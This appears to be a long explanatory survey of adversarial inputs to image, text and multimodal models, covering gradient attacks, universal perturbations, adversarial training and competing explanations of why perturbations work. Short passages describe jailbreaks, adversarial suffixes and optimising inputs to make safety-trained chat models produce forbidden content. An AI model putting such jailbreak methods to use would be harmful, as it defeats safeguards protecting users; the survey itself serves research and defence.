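# Adversarial inputs to vision, language and multimodal models, and the effort to explain which changes to a prompt matter

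## What an adversarial input is, and what it would take to explain one

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give an output its makers did not intend. The change, whether to pixels, words, formatting or layout, is called the perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates early instances to work by the computer scientists Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to compute such inputs for neural networks. Researchers have since built them for speech recognisers, video classifiers and chat models that accept images. How far anyone can explain why a particular change works is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because "explain" can mean several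 things.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known altered image, a photograph of a panda. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the pixel values were shifted by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, it labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical to a person. It is surprising that an invisible change affected the label at all, and more surprising that the model was far more confident in the wrong label than in the right one. General sensitivity to small changes does not explain this, since random noise of the same size often has almost no effect.

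The altered sentence comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. Their classifier sorted news items into four topics, working character by character, and it filed an item about the Soweto township's 100th birthday under World with 57% confidence. Then they changed "mood" to "mooP". The classifier moved the item to Science and Technology, with 95% confidence. This perturbation is in plain view, but a reader takes it for a typo and carries on: when Ebrahimi and colleagues gave crowd workers clean and altered items to sort, median accuracy slipped only from 87.49% to 85.71%. The puzzle here is the direction of the error. A stray capital P has nothing to do with science. (One-letter cases are the striking ones. On average the attack changed about 4% of an item's characters.)

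Goodfellow (2018), who coined the usual term "adversarial examples", noted that the field has no agreed definition and argued that the change to the input need not be small or imperceptible. Chat models make this wider definition necessary. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. One kind of jailbreak, the adversarial suffix, is a visible and usually unreadable string of tokens at the end of the request.

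### The attack as a search

Ebrahimi and colleagues did not find the capital P by guesswork. Training a model means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct one. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input, usually to push the same loss up. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this in a form that covers images, text and sound; for a single input it comes to

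$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

where $F$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $\delta$ the perturbation, $y$ the correct output, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the limit. The subscript $p$ fixes how the attacker measures size. With $p=\infty$ the limit caps the largest change to any single element, as in the panda image, where $\epsilon$ was 0.007. With $p=0$ it caps the number of elements that change, which suits text: Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters. An attacker who has a particular wrong answer in mind puts that answer in place of $y$ and minimises the loss. For a jailbreak, the aim is to maximise the probability that the output contains forbidden content. That probability is awkward to compute, so attackers may maximise a stand-in, such as the score from a separate classifier that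 detects harmful text.

The search uses the gradient to choose which changes to make. The gradient is a list with one number for each element of the input, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that element increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass.

A toy model shows how much the direction of a change matters. The model only adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5. Shifting each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the total by about 0.03, because the effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this argument and applied it to deep networks with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel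 by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Researchers still dispute whether deep networks resemble the simple sum closely enough for the argument to explain their adversarial inputs.

### How text and images become vectors

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the open model Qwen3.5-9B, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. At each position, a typical layer first uses attention, which computes a weight for each earlier position and mixes in information from those positions according to the weights. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Each step adds its output to that position's vector. After the last layer,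 the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token. The vector of activations at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer.

An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible values, close enough together for an attacker to treat them as continuous. That is the advantage Vassilev and colleagues see in images: gradient methods apply to them directly. Tokens offer no such small steps. Nothing lies halfway between "mood" and "moon" that anyone could type. Ebrahimi and colleagues got round this by writing each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ removes one 1 and adds another, so the gradient gives an estimate of the change in loss:

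$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible swap by its estimated effect. The estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a swap is a much larger one. The search therefore keeps several promising candidates and recomputes the gradient after each swap.

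Limits are also harder to set for text. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review alters only one word, but the model should change its answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level sentiment classifier and required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech, they could build only 41 adversarial inputs, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. Their character-level attack succeeded on more than 90% of items, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. The two attacks used different models and datasets, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an attack's apparent power depends heavily on which changes are allowed.

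A vision-language model takes both kinds of input. The chat models of this type join an image encoder to a language model, and the join can be very simple. In LLaVA, an early open design by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP cuts the image $X_v$ into square patches and outputs a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v=g(X_v)$. A learned matrix $W$ then converts these features into vectors of the same length as the word embeddings:

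$$H_v=W\,Z_v$$

The language model receives the vectors $H_v$ in one sequence with the embeddings of the user's words, and the same layers process both. The successor model, LLaVA-1.5, replaces $W$ with a two-layer network. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes it as using a version of CLIP that takes images 336 pixels wide and divides them into patches 14 pixels wide. This produces 24 × 24, or 576, image vectors, which come before a question that may be a dozen words long.

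Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 examples of instructions about images. They never updated CLIP. Jain and colleagues point out that pretrained encoders of this kind can have the same weaknesses as image classifiers.

Later designs keep this outline but connect the image encoder to the language model in more complex ways. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one vector. The model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the activations of the language model's first three layers, so the image enters at several points. The Qwen Team first train only the merging component, then train all the parts together.

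Adding an image input to a language model gives an attacker a continuous input to manipulate, which text does not provide. A person typing can supply only embeddings from the vocabulary, whereas an image vector need not match any word's embedding. Small changes to pixels move the image vectors by small amounts, within the range the encoder can produce, and the gradient of the language model's loss runs back through the join and the encoder to the pixels.

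### Access, reach and success

White-box access means being able to see a model's weights and gradients. Black-box access means working without them, typically by sending inputs and observing the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more strictly, as full knowledge including the training data, and call everything in between "gray-box". Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 peer-reviewed works on multimodal models, of which 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, and the rest were gray-box or mixed.

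A universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on many different inputs, such as a single pattern that causes errors when added to most photographs. Transfer means that an attack built on one model or prompt also works on another. The two properties are independent, so a suffix might work on every request to one model and on no other model. Transfer makes white-box methods useful against closed systems, since an attacker can run the search on an open model and try the result on a closed one.

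The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended output, as scored by a stated judge. Judging is trivial for a classifier, but the rate still depends on what counts as success. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported 98.16% when any wrong label counted, and the rate fell as they required the classifier to be more confident in the wrong label. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether a paragraph of free text amounts to compliance, and a keyword match, a human reader and a second language model may well score the same text differently.

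Searching for a perturbation is different from ordinary rewording. People rephrase questions, add line breaks and make typos without any loss function in mind, and the output sometimes changes even though the meaning has not. This prompt sensitivity describes how a model behaves across typical variants, whereas an attack is a search for the worst variant available. Two training experiments show how much typical and worst-case changes can differ. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, a digit classifier misread 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on such images cut the figure to 17.9%, but training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw a weaker version of the same pattern in text, where the attack success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32% after training on gradient-chosen character changes and only to 95.63% after training on random ones. The distinction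 is not perfectly sharp, because trying a thousand innocent paraphrases and keeping the one that fails is also a search.

### Three things "explaining a perturbation" can mean

Someone who asks why "mooP" worked might be asking which parts of the input mattered, what changed inside the model, or why training left the model open to such a change. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

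Identifying which parts of the input mattered seems trivial for "mooP", since the attacker put the P there. It is much harder for the panda, where the change is spread over the whole image, or for a suffix of twenty tokens, where some may do nothing and others may matter only alongside a certain wording of the request. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this task feature attribution. The obvious method is to remove one part at a time and watch the output, but this misses parts that matter only in combination. Shapley values, borrowed from game theory, account for combinations by averaging a part's effect over every possible subset of the others, but the number of subsets doubles with each added part.

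Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of altered words with those of ordinary ones. They found that changing one letter of "local" to make "loral" moved its representation closest to those of words such as "moral" and "coral". They did not test whether such shifts cause the wrong label. In chat models, the best-known candidate for what changes inside the model is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests.

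Ebrahimi and colleagues suggested that character-level models remain vulnerable after training because of how they represent strings. A word-level model gives every unknown string the same "unknown" vector, while a character-level model computes a new vector for any string. This packs the vector space more densely and makes the model more likely to confuse neighbouring strings. Another proposed explanation for vulnerability after training is that many small pixel changes add up. Zhang and colleagues describe data attribution, a related family of methods that scores individual training examples by their influence on an output. These methods can address only part of the question, because neither explanation is about a particular training example. They also take a lot of compute, since the direct method retrains the model once for every example left out.

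*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) covers most of the tools researchers use to study these questions. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Some cover or delete the part and measure the effect, and others compute the score from the gradient. Probing trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, on a model's representations to test whether some property can be predicted from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Activation patching, also known as causal tracing, copies activations from one run of a model into another, for instance from the run on the clean sentence into the run on the altered one. If this restores the original label, the copied activations carried information that the label depends on. A sparse autoencoder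 is a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry represents one recognisable feature. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere.

Any of these tools will return an answer for almost any input, so it matters how faithful an explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes. Zhang and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Probing, patching and sparse autoencoders also require access to a model's internal activations, so an outsider can attack a closed model through queries alone but cannot use these tools to find out what the attack changed inside it.

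## Altered images and the dispute over why they work, 2013 to 2026

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little an image has to change before a network gives it a label that the experimenter picked in advance. For an image $x$ and a chosen label $l$, they looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that does the job:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

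The last condition keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1). Solving this exactly is too hard when the network is deep, so they used an approximation, which found an answer for every image they tried, on every network. They altered photographs chosen at random so that AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labeled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065.

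Neural networks tolerate random changes to an image far better than changes computed to mislead them. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise that made them barely readable, but it classified none correctly under computed perturbations about one-sixteenth as large. This contradicted a long-held assumption in computer vision that a tiny change to a picture would not change the class a network assigned to it. The assumption had seemed reasonable because networks could correctly label photographs they had never seen, which should be harder than labeling a near copy of one they had just got right.

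The perturbations also caused errors in other networks, which a quirk of one training run would not explain. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits in half, trained networks on each half, and tested images altered to mislead one network on the others. A differently shaped network trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of them, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they scaled the perturbations up from 0.06 to 0.1, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%.

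"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) suggested that adversarial inputs are scattered among ordinary images as the rational numbers are among the reals, too rare for a test image ever to be one, yet dense enough that every image has one nearby. The researchers acknowledged that they had no deep understanding of this. They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The eight bounds multiply to roughly 790,000, which would allow a tiny change to grow greatly but doesn't show that it does. Nor do the bounds explain why the same change should work on a different network.

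### From a weighted sum to a one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the scattered pockets were unnecessary, because a model that only adds things up already has the problem. Let the score be $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes it to

$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, each term $w_i\eta_i$ reaches its maximum of $\epsilon|w_i|$ when $\eta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. With $n$ pixel values and a mean absolute weight of $m$, the score then rises by $\epsilon mn$.

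This is why the toy model's score shifted by about 10.5, with weights of 0.01, a step of 0.007 and roughly as many values as a colour image 224 pixels square (224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528). The same weights and step shift the score by only 0.055 on a 28 × 28 digit, which has 784 values. Each value changes by the same amount in both cases, but the larger image has more values, and their changes all push the score in the same direction.

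A deep network is not a weighted sum, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced its loss $J$ with the straight-line approximation at the image in question, $J(x+\eta)\approx J(x)+\eta^\top\nabla_xJ$. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. For a linear classifier this is the worst perturbation possible within the limit. For a deep network it is a bet that the loss stays roughly straight over a step of size $\epsilon$, and the bet paid off. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a single step gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels.

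But the arithmetic shows only how far a score moves. Whether the label flips also depends on how far apart the scores of the competing classes were at the start, and that distance may well grow with the number of pixels too.

### One pattern for many images

Under the scattered-pocket picture, a perturbation should work only at the exact point for which someone computed it. Under the linear picture the direction matters and the starting point hardly does, so one perturbation ought to work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, went looking for such a pattern $v$, small enough to be nearly invisible and satisfying

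$$P\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $\hat k(x)$ is the label the network gives to image $x$ and $\delta$ is the share of images allowed to escape. Their algorithm passes through a set of images. Whenever an image still keeps its label, it adds the smallest push that would take that image across the boundary, then scales the total back to the size limit.

They built a pattern for each of six ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 images per network. The patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on 50,000 images not used to build them. They also worked on other networks, and the one built for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the labels on each of the other five. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, still changed over 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet.

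This supports the idea that direction matters, but a single weak direction doesn't fully explain the results. Rerunning the search on the same network with the images in a different order produced patterns almost at right angles to each other. The network also gave most altered images one of a handful of labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected of occupying unusually large regions of image space. The universal text triggers of 2019 applied the same idea to language.

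In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues (2017) did not require the change to be invisible. They confined it to one small area and optimised it to work anywhere in a scene and under many transformations, so that it would still work when printed. When they put a sticker made for the class "toaster" on a table and photographed the scene, the classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. The explanation that small changes add up over thousands of pixels fits patches less well, because a patch concentrates the change in one small area.

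The main defence grew out of the same mathematics. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on one-step attacks. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in a paper presented in 2018, gave adversarial training the form that later work treats as standard:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. They approximated the inner part by projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for CIFAR-10. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, an ordinary network classified 0.7% of images correctly and an adversarially trained one 61.6%. Accuracy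 on unaltered images was lower with adversarial training, at 87.8% compared with 94.1%. Doubling the attacker's limit cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 61.6% to 14.2%, so the protection did not extend far beyond the size of change used in training.

### Is linearity the cause?

If linearity is the cause, a perturbation looks like noise because it is a map of the signs of a gradient, which need not resemble an object. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this in the simplest case, a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst perturbation raised its error from 1.6% to 99%, but a person looking at the perturbation would not guess that it had anything to do with 3s or 7s.

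Altered images should transfer between networks if networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and showed the altered digits to two shallow models, a linear model and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular learned points. When the shallow models were also wrong, the linear model chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The linear model agreed more often, as the hypothesis predicts, but 54.3% is still a lot of agreement for a model that is supposed not to be linear. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, and conceded that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

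*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account by checking whether networks bend sharply between an image and its altered copy, which would be evidence against it. Networks built from common components are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and behave as a different weighted sum in each. Read strictly, the linear account implies that an image and its altered copy lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption.

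That claim seems too strong. A path can cross many boundaries and stay nearly straight if the slope barely changes at each one, and the fast gradient sign method only requires the path to be nearly straight. Still, an explanation based on straightness doesn't obviously predict extra bends in the attack direction.

A bigger difficulty for the linearity explanation is that adversarially trained networks use the same near-linear components but resist altered images far better. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a network with a hidden layer can represent a resistant function, but ordinary training does not push it to learn one. This is reasonable, but linearity then explains only how small changes add up. Something else has to explain why ordinary training leaves a network so sensitive to these particular directions.

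### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for that something in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. For two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

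$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

People recognize animals by features such as ears and tails. Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs also contain faint patterns that predict the label well and that a tiny change can reverse. Because training rewards only accuracy, a network learns to use both kinds of feature. An attacker can then change the network's answer by reversing the faint patterns, without visibly changing the picture.

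In the experiment that made the paper famous, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a new class for it, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They stored the altered image under the new label, so to a person the training set looks full of dogs labelled "ship" and trucks labelled "frog". They then trained a fresh network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

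In one version they picked the new class at random, so what a person sees in the picture was almost no help in predicting the label. In the other they used a fixed rule that changed each class to one other class. This is the harsher test, because if every dog is labelled "ship", a network that learned the visible shapes should go on to call real dogs ships. Crawford and colleagues later repeated both versions on CIFAR-10.

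| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered images, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have carried information a network can use to recognise frogs and ships. In the random version, a perturbation towards "ship" could also add a trace of something visibly ship-like. In a published response, Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it could account for only a small amount of the accuracy. In the fixed-rule version, the visible features would lead the network to the wrong label, yet it still scored 43.7%.

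On this view, perturbations look like noise to people but are meaningful to networks. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that many different networks produce for the same image, which cancels what is peculiar to each network. In one case, a frog shape emerged. It seems that some of the apparent noise really is noise, and that people can recognise some of what the networks share. This fits the claim that perturbations carry real information about classes, but not the claim that people can't recognise any of it.

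On this view, attacks transfer because separately trained networks learn the same faint patterns from the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, which they had made with a design called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from the set were also the most easily fooled by attacks built on ResNet-50.

Some attacks work even though networks trained on the altered images learn nothing useful from them, which counts against the account. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network but not a group of identically trained networks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment with perturbations of this kind, accuracy dropped to 11.3% for random labels and 7.8% for the fixed rule, which is no better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes, citing Nakkiran's result.

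Crawford and colleagues call these other attacks adversarial bugs, and estimated how common they are by checking whether each altered image also affected networks trained from different random starting points. By a loose threshold, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network when the attacker's limit was 3/255, and 0.2% when it was 8/255. After the small random crops, flips and colour shifts used in training, the network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the images designed not to transfer to other networks, but kept the attacker's label for 95.1% of ordinary attacks. A training method that smooths the loss surface removed many bugs but left the shared patterns as easy to manipulate as before. So the networks have at least two weaknesses, and the explanation from the data covers the one that accounts for a larger share of successful attacks as the attacker's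 limit grows.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a cleaned training set whose images kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network, which they took as evidence that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained this way was right on 42.2% of images when attacks were limited to 3/255, against 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it was right on only 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. The attacks that beat it again mostly used shared patterns, so the network had found brittle features in images meant to be free of them. This complicates the idea that the brittleness is in the data, and Crawford and colleagues concluded that a feature depends on how a network processes an image as well as on the image.

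### Interference between features that share space

If the way a network stores its features matters, superposition is an obvious suspect. Suppose a layer represents feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ of unit length, with strength $a_i$. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and reading off feature $j$ from the representation $h$ also picks up some of the others:

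$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

Few features are active at once on an ordinary image, so the sum of their contributions stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose contributions all push in the same direction.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). The best attack for turning an input of class 1 into class 2 changes the evidence for class 3 in proportion to $v_3^\top(v_2-v_1)$. If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, this value is zero and the evidence for class 3 doesn't change. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the value is −√2 and the attack strongly suppresses class 3, even though its goal involves only classes 1 and 2.

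Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that adversarial changes look like noise because an attack slightly changes many features that share the same space but are otherwise unrelated. Transfer between two networks should then depend on whether they arrange their features similarly.

Gorton and Lewis first studied a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. When the features are rarer, the network stores more of them in the same space, an arrangement called superposition. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, apart from a dip where features settle into opposite pairs. They then tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair of networks they compared, average interference was about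 twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis could run only the reverse test on ResNet18, varying its robustness and estimating superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder of a given sparsity reconstructed its activations. They take this to mean that more robust networks have less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. There may be another, because activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct.

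Their counts of active features also give the account mixed support. In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, as the account predicts, but the one-step fast gradient sign attack raised it only to 128.

In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, the true class of any altered input can be calculated. Each input holds evidence for several classes, the right answer is the class with the most total evidence, and the network must pass everything through a narrow layer. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input, because every change that flipped the network's answer also changed the true class. Attacks succeeded more often as the layer narrowed. With a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

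When the inputs were statistically independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When correlations between the inputs made every run arrange the classes in nearly the same way, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best perturbation from the geometry of the narrow layer and found that real attacks pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This gives the superposition explanation less support than it seems to, because the toy network is linear. For a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which also follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. A variant with one nonlinear step matched equally well. Superposition adds a reason why the weights take the form they do.

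The image experiments go further, because many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the class scores. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and put a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how each attack affected classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the interference between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Other datasets and two other network designs showed the same trend. Separate training runs also produced similar interference patterns, as the explanation of transfer requires.

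So interference helps predict what an attack looks like, but a control experiment by Stevinson and colleagues casts doubt on whether it determines if the attack succeeds. With the narrow layer at two dimensions, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 57.6% of clean images and 11.5% of attacked ones. At ten dimensions, with far less interference, it correctly classified 89.1% and 13.8%. If interference in that layer were the main cause of successful attacks, widening the layer should have improved accuracy on attacked images much more. The wider network kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack, about 15% compared with 20%.

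Stevinson and colleagues reasonably read these figures as showing that vulnerability is not a side effect of low capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% with the wider layer. A defender of the superposition explanation could add that the earlier layers also have superposition, which the experiment did not change. In that case, the evidence from the output layer cannot settle whether superposition explains the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s is a reason for the same caution, because it has no hidden layer in which to store features.

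The accounts are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain even the mislabelling experiment, if perturbations are interfering combinations of individually useful features. The accounts differ mainly on whether a faint pattern is brittle because of what it is or because of how a network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature could be robust in one arrangement and brittle in another. Testing that would require giving a realistic network more room to store features throughout, keeping the data the same, and seeing whether the attacks weaken.

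### What fine-tuning changes inside a vision transformer

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, compared a network's internals before and after it became more robust. Their "adversarial" images were ordinary photographs with blur or random noise added, without any search for a worst case. They fine-tuned copies of a Google vision transformer on 10,000 such images each. The heaviest blur training raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It barely improved accuracy on noisy images, and training on noise barely improved accuracy on blurred ones.

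To see where the gain came from, they applied the network's final classifier to the representation at each layer. After fine-tuning, the correct class began to rank first at an earlier layer. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer and compared the features active for a clean image with those active for its corrupted copy. The features matched nearly as well before fine-tuning as after, so the network had improved without any obvious change in the features it used at that layer.

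This does not necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's finding that more robust networks were easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, because the two studies concern different kinds of robustness. Gorton and Lewis's networks had been trained against computed attacks, and Goodfellow and colleagues had found much earlier that training on random noise gives almost no protection against those. Gao and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence for or against superposition as a cause of adversarial vulnerability. It does show that a network can get better at handling corrupted images while its features near the output change little, so robustness to blur or noise is a poor proxy for robustness to attack. Running their layer-by-layer comparison on a transformer fine-tuned against gradient attacks would provide evidence relevant to the dispute.

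## Text attacks as a way to study models, 2016 to 2020

Changing one word of a text can change the correct answer, whereas an invisible change to a photograph doesn't change its correct label. Researchers who adapted attacks to text therefore had to show that the meaning, or at least the correct answer, had stayed the same, usually by asking people. The advantage of perturbing words is that researchers can count how often a word occurs in a training set and which labels it appears with, which is impractical for a faint pattern of pixel changes. For a few years, researchers often used the same experiment to attack a text model and to interpret it.

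### Sentences that distract

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem of preserving meaning by leaving the original text unchanged. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A model answers each question by selecting a span of text from the paragraph. Their attack appended a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it to the end of the paragraph.

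A program drafted the sentence by replacing words in the question with antonyms or with similar names and numbers, choosing a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, and combining the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowd workers then fixed the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the true answer. For example, the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

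SQuAD scores answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs up to 100. The average across sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the program tried several versions of the sentence and kept the most damaging one, and to about 46.6 when it picked one version at random. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on the random versions and to 79.5 on the most damaging ones, but choosing the worst of several attempts also picks up ordinary mistakes. Only 27.3% of people's errors on the most damaging versions came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

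A vision model fooled by an altered photograph is reacting to a change that shouldn't matter. Jia and Liang found the opposite fault in reading models, which treated a sentence with similar wording as if it meant the same thing. They called this overstability, and the pattern of errors supports it. An ensemble of BiDAF, a reading model of the period, held up better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. Question and paragraph shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the cases where the ensemble resisted the attack, compared with 21.0% of the cases where it failed. It also did better on short questions, where swapping one word leaves the added sentence with few words that match the question.

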